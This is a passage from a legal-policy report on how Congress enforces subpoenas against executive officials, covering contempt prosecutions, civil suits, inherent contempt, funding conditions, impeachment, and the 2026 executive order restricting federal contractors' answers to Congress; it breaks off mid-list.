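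Congress discovered the problem in the case of Anne Gorsuch, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency. In November 1982 a House subcommittee subpoenaed her files on the clean-up of toxic waste sites, and President Reagan told her to withhold several dozen documents from open law enforcement cases. On December 16 the House voted 259 to 105 to hold her in contempt, and the Justice Department sued the House the same day. A judge dismissed the suit in February 1983, reasoning that Gorsuch could raise executive privilege as a defence if prosecutors charged her. But the US attorney had not taken her case to a grand jury. The White House still agreed that month to let the subcommittee see the documents, because the dispute had become a scandal about the agency. Gorsuch resigned in March.

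Fisher concludes that the statute works badly when the Justice Department's own interests are at stake. They were in this case, because Gorsuch was relying on privilege doctrines that the department had developed. Prosecutors did charge Rita Lavelle, another official at the agency, after Reagan had fired her. A jury acquitted her of contempt, but another later convicted her of lying to Congress.

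The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) turned the department's inaction into a rule in its May 1984 opinion, *Prosecution for Contempt of Congress of an Executive Branch Official*. The opinion concluded that a US attorney need not prosecute, or even refer to a grand jury, an official who claims executive privilege on the president's instructions. OLC argued that Congress had never meant the contempt statute to cover such officials, that prosecutors always have discretion over whom to charge, and that presidents would hesitate to claim the privilege if their subordinates could go to jail for it.

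It does seem unfair to jail a subordinate for obeying the president in a dispute that no court has resolved. A 1966 case described in GPO's *House Practice* (2003), a guide to House procedure, also gives some support to the argument about discretion. The statute gives the Speaker a "duty" too, and the D.C. Circuit held that the Speaker was wrong to treat it as automatic when the House had adjourned. But the statute has no exception for officials, and OLC's rule lets the president who claimed the privilege prevent a criminal court from reviewing the claim. OLC suggested that Congress could bring a civil suit instead, but the department's lawyers have since argued in every such suit that judges should not hear it.

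Administrations of both parties have followed the 1984 rule. The House voted for contempt against Harriet Miers and Joshua Bolten in 2008, Attorney General Eric Holder in 2012, Attorney General William Barr and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross in 2019, and Attorney General Merrick Garland in 2024. Prosecutors charged none of them. The Congressional Research Service expects criminal contempt to fail against executive branch officials in "many, if not most, circumstances".

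### Bannon and Navarro

The House committee investigating the January 6 attack had more success because its targets had served a former president. It subpoenaed Steve Bannon, who had left the White House in 2017, and Peter Navarro, who had advised President Trump until January 2021. Both cited Trump's executive privilege and gave the committee nothing. The Biden administration prosecuted them, juries convicted them in 2022 and 2023, and each served four months in prison in 2024. The administration declined to charge two other former aides, Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, whom the House had also voted to hold in contempt.

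The convictions punished Bannon and Navarro without getting the committee its information. By the time they went to prison, the committee no longer existed.

On July 21, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld Navarro's conviction in an opinion by Judge Patricia Millett (2026), in *United States of America v. Peter K. Navarro*. Navarro's facts were poor. When the committee's lawyer asked whether he would accept a subpoena by email, he replied within three minutes: "Yes. No counsel. Executive privilege." He had not seen the subpoena or spoken to Trump. He later testified that Trump had made the claim clear in a short telephone call, but he gave no details, and the trial judge found that Trump had never made it. The D.C. Circuit made three rulings that matter beyond his case:

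- Only a president, or someone the president has authorised, can claim executive privilege. The judges left open whether the president must also consider the matter personally and take some definite step to make the claim.
- A claim of privilege does not excuse a person who ignores an entire subpoena when the privilege could not cover some of the material. The committee had asked about Navarro's published book and public statements.
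- A person "willfully" defaults by deliberately failing to comply. An honest but mistaken belief that the privilege applied is no defence.

Millett also pointed out that no court has recognised the immunity from testifying that OLC claims for presidential advisers. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that it existed, because Navarro would lose either way.

These rulings create some risk for officials who refuse a subpoena on their agency's objections alone, before the president has claimed anything. If a court later rejects the objections, good faith will not be a defense. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so a later administration could prosecute. The risk is limited, however. A president can pardon such officials before leaving office, and those who followed a written OLC opinion would argue that the government cannot punish people for taking its own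 legal advice. Millett was discussing confidential advice and advisers' immunity, so a claim about military secrets could raise different questions. She also stressed that Congress and President Biden had agreed that Navarro should testify, so the court had no conflict between the branches to resolve.

By then the government had stopped defending the conviction. The Trump administration withdrew its brief in August 2025 but did not ask the court to dismiss the appeal, so Navarro's lawyer argued the case unopposed.

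The administration has gone further for Bannon by seeking to undo his conviction for contempt of Congress. The D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction in 2024. When the D.C. Circuit (2025) refused to rehear the case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that only the Supreme Court could narrow the statute if it was too broad. Bannon asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In February 2026 Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, asked the trial court to dismiss the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Moves to Void Bannon’s Contempt of Congress Conviction* (2026), this could keep the justices from weakening the statute. In April the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling at the government's request and sent the case back.

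Pirro had written only that the dismissal was "in the interests of justice". On August 26 the trial judge, Carl Nichols, a Trump appointee, refused the request because prosecutors had not properly explained it, but he let them try again, according to the Associated Press' *Judge, for now, refuses to dismiss Steve Bannon's conviction* (2026). The department filed a fuller motion on November 5, and Bannon's lawyers did not object. No ruling on it appears to have become public by early December, so the jury's verdict still stands. A dismissal would be largely symbolic for Bannon, who has served the sentence.

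The reasons in the new motion matter more to Congress than the result, because witnesses whom the new Democratic majorities plan to call will have noticed them. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ moves to wipe out MAGA ally's contempt conviction* (2026) quotes the department as writing that it should not pursue a former adviser who defied a January 6 subpoena because of "an asserted belief that he was protected by executive privilege". The 1984 rule protected officials who carried out a president's actual claim of privilege. The motion would spare someone who merely believed there was one, although the D.C. Circuit held in July that such a belief is no defence.

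### Civil suits

A committee can sue without a prosecutor's help. It asks a judge to declare that the official must comply, and an official who then disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. The marshals who enforce court orders also work for the Justice Department, though administrations have generally obeyed final rulings in these disputes. But the department first disputes the committee's right to sue, and settling that can take longer than the argument about the documents.

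The House Judiciary Committee brought the first modern suit of this kind against Miers and Bolten, President George W. Bush's chief of staff. It had subpoenaed them in June 2007 over the removed prosecutors. The department argued that the committee had suffered no injury that a court could remedy, and that no statute let the House sue. Judge John Bates rejected both arguments on July 31, 2008. He held that losing information was a real injury to the committee and that its constitutional power to investigate implied a right to sue. He ordered Miers to appear and claim privilege question by question. The D.C. Circuit put the order on hold that October, and the two sides reached a deal in March 2009, six weeks after Bush left office.

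Holder's case began with Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let suspected smugglers buy guns, hoping to trace the weapons to Mexican drug cartels. The House Oversight Committee subpoenaed the Justice Department's records in October 2011. President Obama claimed privilege in June 2012 over internal discussions of how to respond to Congress, and the committee sued that August. Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled in September 2013 that the court could hear the case. She thought giving the executive branch an unreviewable right to withhold papers from Congress would do more damage to the Constitution than deciding this dispute would.

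In January 2016 she ordered the department to hand over many of the documents. She accepted that the deliberative process privilege could apply against Congress, but the department had already described much of the same material in a public report by its inspector general, so further secrecy protected little. The department complied that April. This is the committee victory over a sitting president's claim mentioned above, and it depended on that earlier publication, which was unusual. An agency that had published nothing about a secret programme would be in a stronger position.

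The McGahn litigation shows how long the argument about the right to sue can last. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and sued in August. After Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson ordered him to appear, the case went through the following stages in the D.C. Circuit:

- In February 2020 three judges ruled, 2 to 1, that courts could not hear the suit, partly because Congress had political means of pressing its demand.
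- In August the full court reversed that decision, 7 to 2, and held that the committee had suffered the kind of injury that lets a plaintiff sue.
- Later that month the original three judges ruled against the committee again, 2 to 1, because no statute authorised it to sue.
- In October the full court agreed to reconsider that ruling too, which cancelled it.

The Biden administration settled the case before the next hearing, and McGahn gave the committee a private interview in June 2021. A House committee's injury is therefore enough to give it standing in the federal courts in Washington, but no binding decision settles whether it also needs a statute authorizing the suit. The three trial judges all thought a committee didn't need one.

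| | Miers and Bolten | Holder | McGahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | June 2007 | October 2011 | April 2019 |
| First ruling for the committee | July 2008 | September 2013 | November 2019 |
| End of the dispute | Agreement in March 2009 | Settlement in 2019 | Interview in June 2021 |
| Time from subpoena to end | About 21 months | More than seven years | About 25 months |
| President at the start and end | Bush, then Obama | Obama, then Trump | Trump, then Biden |

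All three disputes continued after the president who started them left office. Courts can move much faster. In the criminal case over Nixon's tapes, the Supreme Court ruled about three months after the special prosecutor's subpoena, with a trial approaching. Trump's suit over the January 6 records went through three levels of courts in about the same time in 2021 and 2022. But in neither case could anyone cause years of delay by disputing whether Congress had a right to sue.

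A 1978 statute lets the Senate bring a civil suit in the federal court in Washington to enforce a subpoena, and the Senate has used it mostly against private people. The statute does not cover federal officials acting in their official capacity if they refuse because of a governmental privilege that the executive branch has authorised. It does cover officials who rely on a personal right, such as the right not to incriminate themselves. A Senate committee seeking a secret from the secretary of defense would therefore have to sue under the general law, as House committees do. The department would answer that the exception shows Congress did not want such suits. Bates rejected a similar argument in Miers's case, but no appeals court has settled the point.

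Congress could remove most of these obstacles by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas* acknowledges that recent disputes could suggest the existing methods are sometimes inadequate, especially against current and former officials. The Protecting Our Democracy Act, which the House passed in December 2021, would have given both chambers an express right to sue, required courts to expedite those suits, and let judges fine officials who wrongly defied a subpoena. It would also have barred agencies from paying the fines for them. The Senate never passed it, and presidents have little reason to sign such a bill.

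### Inherent contempt

Either chamber can also have its sergeant-at-arms arrest a defiant person, and can then try and imprison that person itself. The Supreme Court has repeatedly approved this power. In *Anderson v. Dunn* (1821), it upheld the House's arrest of John Anderson, who had tried to bribe a member. It limited the House to "the least possible power adequate to the end proposed" and said the imprisonment had to end when the House adjourned. *McGrain*, the Teapot Dome case, began when a Senate officer arrested Mally Daugherty in Ohio for ignoring a subpoena.

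The most recent leading case concerned William MacCracken, a lawyer and former Commerce Department official who had let clients remove papers the Senate had subpoenaed in its investigation of airmail contracts. In 1934 the Senate tried him and sentenced him to ten days in jail. He argued that the Senate could detain people only to make them comply, not to punish something they had already done. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), and MacCracken served the ten days.

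No chamber has detained anyone for contempt since. A trial takes time that members need for other business, and the criminal statute seemed to offer a simpler way to impose a longer sentence. Inherent contempt can also be slow. When Daugherty challenged his arrest, the Supreme Court took almost three years to rule.

None of these decisions exempts executive branch officials. In 1916 the House arrested H. Snowden Marshall, a US attorney in New York, over an insulting letter to a subcommittee. The Supreme Court ordered his release because the insult had not obstructed the House's work, not because he was a federal prosecutor. Defying a subpoena does obstruct that work directly. But the Justice Department argued in its 1984 opinion that an official who asserts the president's privilege is constitutionally protected from inherent contempt as well as from prosecution. The courts have not ruled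 on this argument.

The practical obstacles to an arrest are worse than the legal ones. A secretary of defense works in a guarded building and travels with armed federal agents, who take orders from the executive branch. Bates imagined a stand-off between the House's sergeant-at-arms and federal officers over custody of Bolten, and thought that arresting a senior official would risk a constitutional crisis. The House could wait until the secretary came to the Capitol to discuss the budget, but then secretaries would stop coming. A former official without guards would be easier to arrest. Anyone detained could ask a judge for release, and the judge would then probably have to rule on the privilege claim, which might be what the committee wanted.

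Some members would rather impose fines. In July 2024 Representative Anna Paulina Luna proposed fining Garland $10,000 a day until he gave the House a recording of President Biden's interview with a special counsel. The resolution failed 204 to 210, with four Republicans joining the Democrats against it. A fine avoids a physical confrontation and fits the Supreme Court's preference that Congress use the least possible power. But neither chamber has a modern precedent for fining an outsider or an obvious way to collect the money. A chamber that asked a court to enforce the fine would be back in a civil suit. The Protecting Our Democracy Act was more practical because it left the fines to judges.

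### When a Congress ends

Each newly elected House is legally a new body. Its predecessor's subpoenas expire on January 3 of odd-numbered years, and anyone its predecessor detained must be released by then. The D.C. Circuit relied on the subpoenas' coming expiration when it put Bates's order on hold in October 2008. The appeal could not be completed before the House's term ended, and the judges thought a new Congress and a new president might settle the matter themselves.

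A new House can reissue the subpoena and take over the lawsuit, as successive Republican majorities did in Holder's case, but a House with a different majority may drop the suit. Senate subpoenas can remain in force after an election because only a third of senators face election at a time and the courts treat the Senate as a continuing body. But the Senate's civil enforcement statute doesn't cover privilege claims.

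A criminal case can continue after a Congress ends because the offence is complete once the person fails to comply. Navarro was tried eight months after the term of the House that cited him ended.

The timing favours the present administration. A subpoena that the new House issues in February 2027 will expire on January 3, 2029, seventeen days before Trump's term ends. If a suit to enforce it took as long as the McGahn case, the subpoena would expire before the suit was finished.

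### Officials whom the president supports

Criminal contempt is close to useless against a serving official who has the president's support. The president's own appointees would have to bring the case, and administrations of both parties have refused to do so. At most, the threat of later prosecution might worry officials who refuse to comply before the president has claimed privilege. Inherent contempt has better legal support than its long disuse suggests, but to enforce it, the House or Senate would have to overpower or evade armed federal agents.

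The remaining option is a civil suit, which would have the best chance if a committee issued a narrow subpoena in the first weeks of a new Congress, won a vote of the full House authorising a suit, and immediately asked the judge for a fast schedule. Even then, the department could spend months disputing whether the House needs a statute to sue. If the documents were national security secrets, the judge would then have to consider the unsettled questions about harm and state secrets, and would probably push both sides towards supervised access, as in the telephone company case.

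A committee could realistically hope to win in court within two years, but it should not count on getting the documents in time to affect the next budget. If the programme might be dangerous or irreversible by the time the court rules, a victory could come too late to matter.

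## What can Congress do without a court or a prosecutor?

Congress can withhold something a president wants, such as money or a confirmed appointee, until it receives the documents. It can also impeach officials who refuse, and publish secrets it already has. These methods can work faster than a lawsuit, and none needs the Justice Department. But most need a majority, and a president can veto the only one that creates a new legal duty.

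| Tool | Whose agreement it needs | What the president can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing money | A majority of either chamber | Look for money Congress has already provided |
| Attaching a demand to a bill | Both chambers, usually including 60 senators | Veto the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber override |
| Delaying a nomination | One senator to slow it, a majority to stop it | Appoint someone temporarily |
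| Impeachment | A House majority to charge, two-thirds of the Senate to remove | Refuse to cooperate and wait for the vote |
| Publishing a secret | A majority of the intelligence committee, and of its chamber if the president objects | Object, and share less in future |

### Money and bills that must pass

A committee that wants a report can leave a programme out of the next budget, or write into law a condition that withholds part of the money until the agency delivers the report. Congressional staff call the second method "fencing" the money.

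Either chamber can refuse money on its own, because a spending bill must pass both. A fence, which withholds money until a condition is met, is a law, so the president has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto. Committees therefore attach fences to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence authorisation act or the spending bills that keep agencies open.

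Members of Congress often support the programme they are asking about, and cutting off a radar's funding to get a report on it would hurt the armed forces. So until they get the report, members usually hold back money for something less important, such as an office's travel budget, which puts less pressure on the agency. The threat of withholding money is weaker still when Congress has already approved funding for several years. A law of July 2025, for example, gave the military about $150 billion that it can spend until 2029.

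A president may also claim that the restriction on funds is unconstitutional. In 1960 Attorney General William Rogers advised that Congress could not cut off a foreign aid office's money in response to President Eisenhower's refusal to hand over its papers. No court has settled whether Rogers was right. Congress has a good answer, since the Constitution gives the presidency no money of its own to spend.

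### The boat-strike videos

On September 2, 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was smuggling drugs, then struck again and killed two survivors. By mid-December they had carried out more than twenty other strikes. Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September and October to ask for the orders behind the strikes and the legal reasoning. They published their letters at the end of October because they had not received the documents. The administration gave lawmakers at least 13 briefings, according to NewsNation's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos*, but they did not satisfy the Democrats.

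The two armed services committees then put a fence in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, letting the Office of the Secretary of Defense spend "not more than 75 percent" of its travel money until Hegseth met several conditions. House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Summary* (2025) lists copies of all execute orders (the formal commands to begin an operation) and all unedited video of strikes on designated terrorist organisations in the region. The Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes* adds an unrelated report on the military's lessons from the war in Ukraine. The limit covers travel money for the whole office, although news reports called it Hegseth's travel budget.

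The House passed the act 312 to 112 on December 10 (Army Times, *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release*, 2025). The Senate agreed 77 to 20 on December 17, and President Trump signed it the next day (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*). But a signature does not guarantee full compliance. In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), Trump said the administration would interpret another provision, about the form of budget requests, in a way that did not impair the president's management of the executive branch.

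Congress saw some of the material before the act became law. On December 4 an admiral showed a few senior members the video of the September 2 strike. In mid-December Hegseth promised to give both armed services committees the unedited video and the execute order by the next day, according to PBS's *What's in the massive spending bill giving the military more funding*. He refused to release the full video to the public.

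That promise covered one strike, while the act demanded video of all of them. No public record appears to show whether the committees received the rest, or when the office regained access to the money. The fence probably helped to get the wider viewing, since Hegseth made the offer while the bill was moving through Congress. But the first showing came before either chamber had voted, when the second strike had become a scandal and Trump had spoken in favour of releasing the video. The episode is good evidence that a Republican Congress would put a demand for secret material into law against a Republican administration, but weaker evidence that losing a quarter of a travel budget makes a defence secretary comply.

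### Nominations

The Senate must confirm the heads of departments and most other senior officials, so senators can ask for documents before they vote. The best example involving secrets is John Brennan's nomination to lead the CIA in 2013. The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted the Justice Department's legal opinions on killing American citizens abroad who were suspected of terrorism. The Obama administration let members read some of them on February 6, the day before Brennan's hearing. In March it agreed to show them the rest, and the committee approved Brennan 12 to 3.

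Senators can also use a nomination to change the executive branch's rules. In 2017 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised that individual members of Congress "do not have the authority to conduct oversight" unless their chamber or a committee authorizes them. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, held up Trump's nominee to head OLC and called on the White House to drop the opinion. The White House dropped it, according to the American Constitution Society (2026). Grassley succeeded because he could delay something the president wanted and because he belonged to the president's party, which made it hard to dismiss him as an opponent.

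A single senator can slow a nomination by refusing the unanimous consent that the Senate uses to save time. The majority can still confirm the nominee, and since late 2025 it has been able to confirm many lower-ranking nominees together in one vote. A majority that opposes the president can decline to hold the vote at all. Presidents can respond by filling posts without Senate confirmation. Aaron Reitz became US attorney in Houston this way in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Warning letters to Democrats thrust Texas prosecutor into spotlight* (2026).

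### Impeachment

The Constitution gives the House "the sole Power of Impeachment", the power to charge the president or another official with serious misconduct. The Senate then holds a trial. A committee considering impeachment does not need to connect its questions to a possible law. Because it is investigating past misconduct, it can also explain why it needs the exact words of a document. The Watergate committee could not do this when it asked for Nixon's tapes to help it write legislation. A president who could withhold the evidence would also control the investigation of their own conduct. President Polk accepted in 1846 that the House could obtain the most secret papers in an impeachment.

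OLC accepted less than that in an opinion of January 2020, written after the House impeached Trump over Ukraine. It conceded that the impeachment power includes the power to investigate and compel evidence, but said committees may not use that power until the full House votes to authorise them. The House held that vote on October 31, 2019, more than five weeks after Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced the inquiry. OLC concluded that the impeachment subpoenas issued before the vote had no legal force. It had also advised in November 2019 that executive privilege still applies in an impeachment.

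OLC relied on the votes the House took before investigating earlier presidents. The Constitution does not mention such a vote, and a federal judge in Washington had rejected the same argument in October 2019. The Supreme Court later vacated the decision in that case because the dispute was over. A House majority can avoid the objection by voting before it sends its first subpoena.

Congress still has to enforce the stronger claim. In 2019 the White House and the departments produced no documents in response to the impeachment inquiry's subpoenas, but seventeen current and former officials testified, several against instructions. The House then charged Trump with obstructing Congress, and the Senate acquitted him on that charge, 53 to 47. A president who can count on 34 senators does not have to fear removal, but may still fear public testimony.

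The House can also impeach cabinet officers, but only if a majority votes to do so. In November 2026 the House, still under Republican control, set aside an attempt to impeach Hegseth. The vote effectively killed the effort in the current Congress, according to a headline carried with ABC News' *White House confronts Democrats over planned probes, claiming possible 'criminality'* (2026).

### Reading a secret into the record

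Members of Congress who already have a secret can make it public in a floor speech or a hearing, and prosecutors can do little about it. The Speech or Debate Clause says that "for any Speech or Debate in either House", members "shall not be questioned in any other Place". It protects them from prosecution or suit for legislative acts, which include speeches, votes, committee reports and hearings.

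The Supreme Court applied the Speech or Debate Clause to secrets in *Gravel v. United States* (1972). On the night of June 29, 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a meeting of a subcommittee on public buildings, where he read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and put the rest of a 47-volume copy into the record. He then arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher, to print the papers. A grand jury investigating the leak subpoenaed Leonard Rodberg, one of Gravel's aides.

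The Court ruled 5 to 4 that the clause protected the meeting but not the publication of the book. Neither Gravel nor Rodberg could be made to answer for what happened at the meeting, because an aide who helps with a legislative act has the same protection as the member. But private publication was "in no way essential to the deliberations of the Senate", so the grand jury could ask about the deal with Beacon Press. It could also ask Rodberg where the papers had come from, as long as the questions did not probe legislative acts. The clause therefore does not protect an official who leaks a document to a senator, even if it protects the senator.

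The clause only helps members who have the secret. It gives them no right to obtain one.

It also leaves them open to punishment by their own chamber, which is not "any other Place". Each chamber can censure a member, take away their committee seats or expel them by a two-thirds vote. Senate rules specifically allow expulsion for disclosing the Senate's confidential business. The House has required its secrecy oath since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service. After Representative Robert Torricelli publicized Richard Nuccio's allegations about the CIA that year, the House ethics committee decided not to punish him because it found the rules ambiguous.

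Presidents can also respond by refusing to share more documents, as President Ford's administration did with Otis Pike's committee in 1975. If a member reads one document aloud, colleagues may lose access to many others.

### Releasing a secret by vote

The Senate created a more orderly way to publish in May 1976, in section 8 of the resolution that set up its Intelligence Committee. It works as follows for classified information that the executive branch gave the committee and wants kept secret:

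1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest, and notifies the president.
2. The president has five days to object. The objection must be personal and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
3. If the president objects, the committee can vote to send the question to the full Senate. Since 2004 the two party leaders, acting together, can send it too.
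4. The Senate debates the matter behind closed doors. It can approve the release of all or part of the information, forbid it, or leave the final decision to the committee.

The House has a similar rule for its Intelligence Committee. The president has five days to object, and the House debates the matter in closed session before the full chamber votes. Under either rule, a majority of one chamber can publish a secret over the president's objection without involving a court or the other chamber. Neither chamber appears to have done so.

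The House committee came closest in 2018. Its Republican staff had written a four-page memorandum for the chairman, Devin Nunes, accusing the FBI and the Justice Department of misleading a court to get permission to spy on Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The committee voted along party lines on January 29 to release it. The FBI publicly expressed "grave concerns" about omissions that affected the memorandum's accuracy. Trump could have objected but instead declassified the memorandum, and the committee published it on February 2.

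The committee also voted to release the Democrats' reply, but a week later the reply was still secret. Trump had sent it back, citing national security, and the committee published an edited version on February 24. As the minority, the Democrats could not have taken the matter to the full House on their own. The rule had worked quickly for a majority whose document the president liked, but that is little evidence of how it would work against a president determined to keep a secret.

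The Senate Intelligence Committee had a harder case in 2014, when the Obama administration wanted to black out parts of its study of CIA interrogations. Some senators suggested using section 8, but the committee negotiated for months and accepted many of the deletions. If it had used section 8, it might have lost a vote of the full Senate, and it would have been solely responsible for any harm that followed.

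### Threats to prosecute investigators

Four days after the November 2026 election, Trump accused the Democrats who plan to investigate the administration of "extortion at the highest level" and ordered the Justice Department to look into it. Extortion means using threats to obtain money or something else of value. Reason's *Trump's legal rationales for prosecuting congressional investigators range from vague to implausible* (2026) questioned how hearings and subpoenas could qualify. Attorney General Todd Blanche did not name a statute that anyone had broken, and said later that week that the department would keep working with Congress.

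On November 9, the White House counsel warned Representative Robert Garcia, objecting to threats meant to deter people from public service and to "process designed merely to abuse or instill fear in the recipient", but was less specific about the crime. Two days later, Reitz began sending letters from Houston telling Garcia and several Democratic senators to preserve their records. Trapnell and Silverman (2026), in *U.S. attorney warns Elizabeth Warren over probes of Trump allies*, report that the letter to Senator Warren cited two civil rights laws, one against officials willfully depriving someone of a constitutional right and one against conspiring to do so. Reitz's theory is that the investigations would punish Trump's supporters for their political views.

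Steve Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, replied that both sets of letters describe Congress's power as far narrower than the Supreme Court has. Vladeck accepts that the power has limits, but points out that they have always been enforced through civil disputes over subpoenas, never through criminal charges. He thinks the Speech or Debate Clause would almost certainly defeat any prosecution of a member for conducting oversight. Senator Richard Blumenthal relied on the same clause, and on the Supreme Court's *Eastland* decision, in a letter telling Reitz to preserve his own records and to confirm by the next evening (Blumenthal 2026).

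Mark Blumberg, who spent nearly 30 years as a civil rights prosecutor at the Justice Department, doubts that the two laws would apply even if the clause did not exist. In *Oversight Is Not a Crime* (2026), published by Justice Connection, he argues that nobody has a constitutional right to avoid a congressional investigation, and that a senator doing an ordinary part of the job does not willfully violate anyone's rights. He concedes that the First Amendment limits how far Congress can expose the members and donors of private groups. A witness can object to a subpoena on that ground.

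Vladeck and Blumberg are right about hearings and subpoenas, but the Speech or Debate Clause does not cover everything the letters mention. The Supreme Court has held that it does not protect what members say to the press or the public. Warren promised investigations in a television interview, and Senator Elissa Slotkin was speaking at a university when she made the remarks that offended Blanche. A prosecutor who based a case on those statements would have to overcome the First Amendment instead, and would still need to show that a political promise had deprived somebody of a right.

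Threats of prosecution could have some effect even without a conviction. Members and their aides may have to hire lawyers, and a junior aide has more reason than a senator to avoid a fight with a US attorney. The administration has also shown that it is willing to seek charges against members. In February 2026 prosecutors tried to indict Democratic lawmakers who had told troops to disobey illegal orders, but a grand jury declined.

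## Can Congress get the secrets from private companies instead?

Congress can often get at least some of the secrets from private companies. These companies build most of the government's weapons and satellites, so they hold copies of many documents that an agency might refuse to give a committee. A company has no executive privilege, and a corporation cannot withhold evidence on the grounds that it might incriminate the corporation. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to stop Congress from getting secrets this way with a legal opinion about the president's private advisers and an executive order about federal contractors. The opinion covers little of what a typical contractor holds, but the order is a more serious obstacle because a company that disobeys it could lose its government business.

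### Why committees ask companies

Democrats had been planning for months to get around White House refusals by subpoenaing companies, colleges and private citizens, according to Axios' *DOJ seeks to shield Trump advisers from Dem probes* (2026). Representative Robert Garcia started in June 2026, before he could compel an answer, by asking Atlantic Industrial Coatings for documents about its $14.7 million no-bid contract to repair the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool, according to Reason's *Trump says contractors should check with him before answering congressional inquiries* (2026).

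Congress can also enforce a subpoena more easily against a company than against a cabinet secretary. The Justice Department's 1984 rule against contempt prosecutions applies to executive branch officials who follow a president's claim of privilege. The 1978 statute that lets the Senate sue to enforce its subpoenas makes an exception for federal officers and employees, and a contractor's executives are neither. A Senate committee could therefore sue a company without the long argument over the right to sue that has delayed House committees.

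A company still can't fully replace an agency as a source of information. It has its own test results, invoices and correspondence, but seldom the internal government records of what officials decided to do with its work.

### The telegraph companies

The House tried this in 1976. For about thirty years, under a programme called SHAMROCK, the telegraph companies RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International had given the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. Bella Abzug's subcommittee subpoenaed both the companies and government employees.

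President Ford responded by extending his claim of executive privilege to the companies, apparently the first time a president had claimed it for private firms. Western Union International appears to have given the subcommittee records despite the claim, while the other companies were more hesitant. Abzug still got more from the companies than from the NSA employee she had subpoenaed, who said almost nothing.

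Ford could ask the companies to refuse, but he had no quick way to punish one that didn't. When AT&T decided later that year to obey a different subpoena, the government had to sue, which let judges consider Congress's side. The November 2026 order lets the White House pressure a company without going to court.

### The opinion on private advisers

On August 10, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised the White House that executive privilege can protect a president's communications with "private advisers". It used the term for anyone outside the executive branch whom a president consults, including state officials and employees of Congress or the courts. The communication must meet three conditions:

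- It relates to an official decision by the president. Conversations about the president's personal affairs do not qualify.
- It involves or reflects communications with the president or the president's direct advisers. Material that those advisers asked for and received can qualify, but the work of people far removed from the president does not.
- It was confidential when it took place, and the president has kept it confidential. A president who posts the contents online gives up the privilege for whatever the post reveals, but not for the rest of the conversation.

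OLC supported this with examples showing that presidents have long sought outside advice. Andrew Jackson relied on an informal "Kitchen Cabinet" of friends and officials. Grover Cleveland invited the banker J.P. Morgan to the White House in 1895, when the Treasury was short of gold, and took his suggestion about buying more. Franklin Roosevelt consulted professors, and Lyndon Johnson asked old friends about Vietnam. But OLC does not describe any of these presidents refusing to tell Congress what the outsiders said.

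OLC had a better argument, based on the purpose of the privilege. If presidents need candid advice, they need it from whoever knows the subject. Outsiders may also need more protection than officials, because the president can order a department head to give a written opinion, but a business leader can decline to get involved in something unpopular.

But business leaders often have a financial interest in the decision, which gives Congress a stronger reason to learn what they said. OLC acknowledged a 2011 law review article suggesting that private involvement weighs strongly in favour of disclosure, because private employees are not the president's subordinates. OLC answered that the privilege belongs to the president, so it does not matter who employs the adviser. That explains who may claim the privilege, but not why a president's interest in secrecy should count for as much when the adviser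 stands to profit.

OLC's precedents only partly support its position. The D.C. Circuit held in 1997 that the privilege covers material that White House advisers "solicited and received from others", which could include private citizens. OLC also relied on a 1993 decision about the health care task force led by Hillary Clinton, in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that a law interfering with a president's ability to consult private citizens would raise constitutional concerns. But that case concerned an open-meetings law, and the court avoided the constitutional question by treating the first lady as a government official. Jonathan Shaub, the law professor who would limit the privilege to concrete harms, told KQ2 that no court had directly tested whether it covers outside advisers. Executive Functions argued that OLC had exaggerated the state of the law.

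### What the opinion leaves open

The White House did not name an adviser or a subject, so OLC did not decide whether the privilege covers any actual conversation. OLC also declined to say what protection applies when other White House officials deal with private people independently of the president. Many companies probably have more contact with those officials than with the president.

Whether a company or outside expert counts as an adviser will depend largely on who started the conversation and why. Wright and Ganapathy (2026), in *What OLC’s Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector*, compare a company that lobbied the White House for a waiver with a person whom officials consulted as an expert. They think the company could not plausibly claim to be an adviser, while the expert would have a better case. Their distinction follows from OLC's own reasoning,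 since a company asking for a favour will speak without a promise of secrecy.

A contractor with military secrets should worry more about OLC's statement, elsewhere in the opinion, that executive privilege gives "absolute protection" to military, diplomatic and sensitive national security secrets. OLC cited *United States v. Nixon*, but the Supreme Court had left that question open in *Nixon*. OLC also cited the telephone company case to show that government papers can stay confidential in a company's hands, but did not mention that the D.C. Circuit in that case had rejected the president's claim to absolute authority.

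### The contractor order

Trump signed Executive Order 14438 on November 20, 2026. Its official title is the White House's *Protecting the Executive’s Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). It applies to any "pending or future congressional request" about a contractor's work or communications with the executive branch, so it covers a polite letter as well as a subpoena. Its main requirements are as follows:

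1. The contractor must immediately tell the White House and the agency it works for about the request.
2. It must obey instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency "has determined are protected by executive privilege".
3. Agencies must make contractors answerable for their subcontractors.
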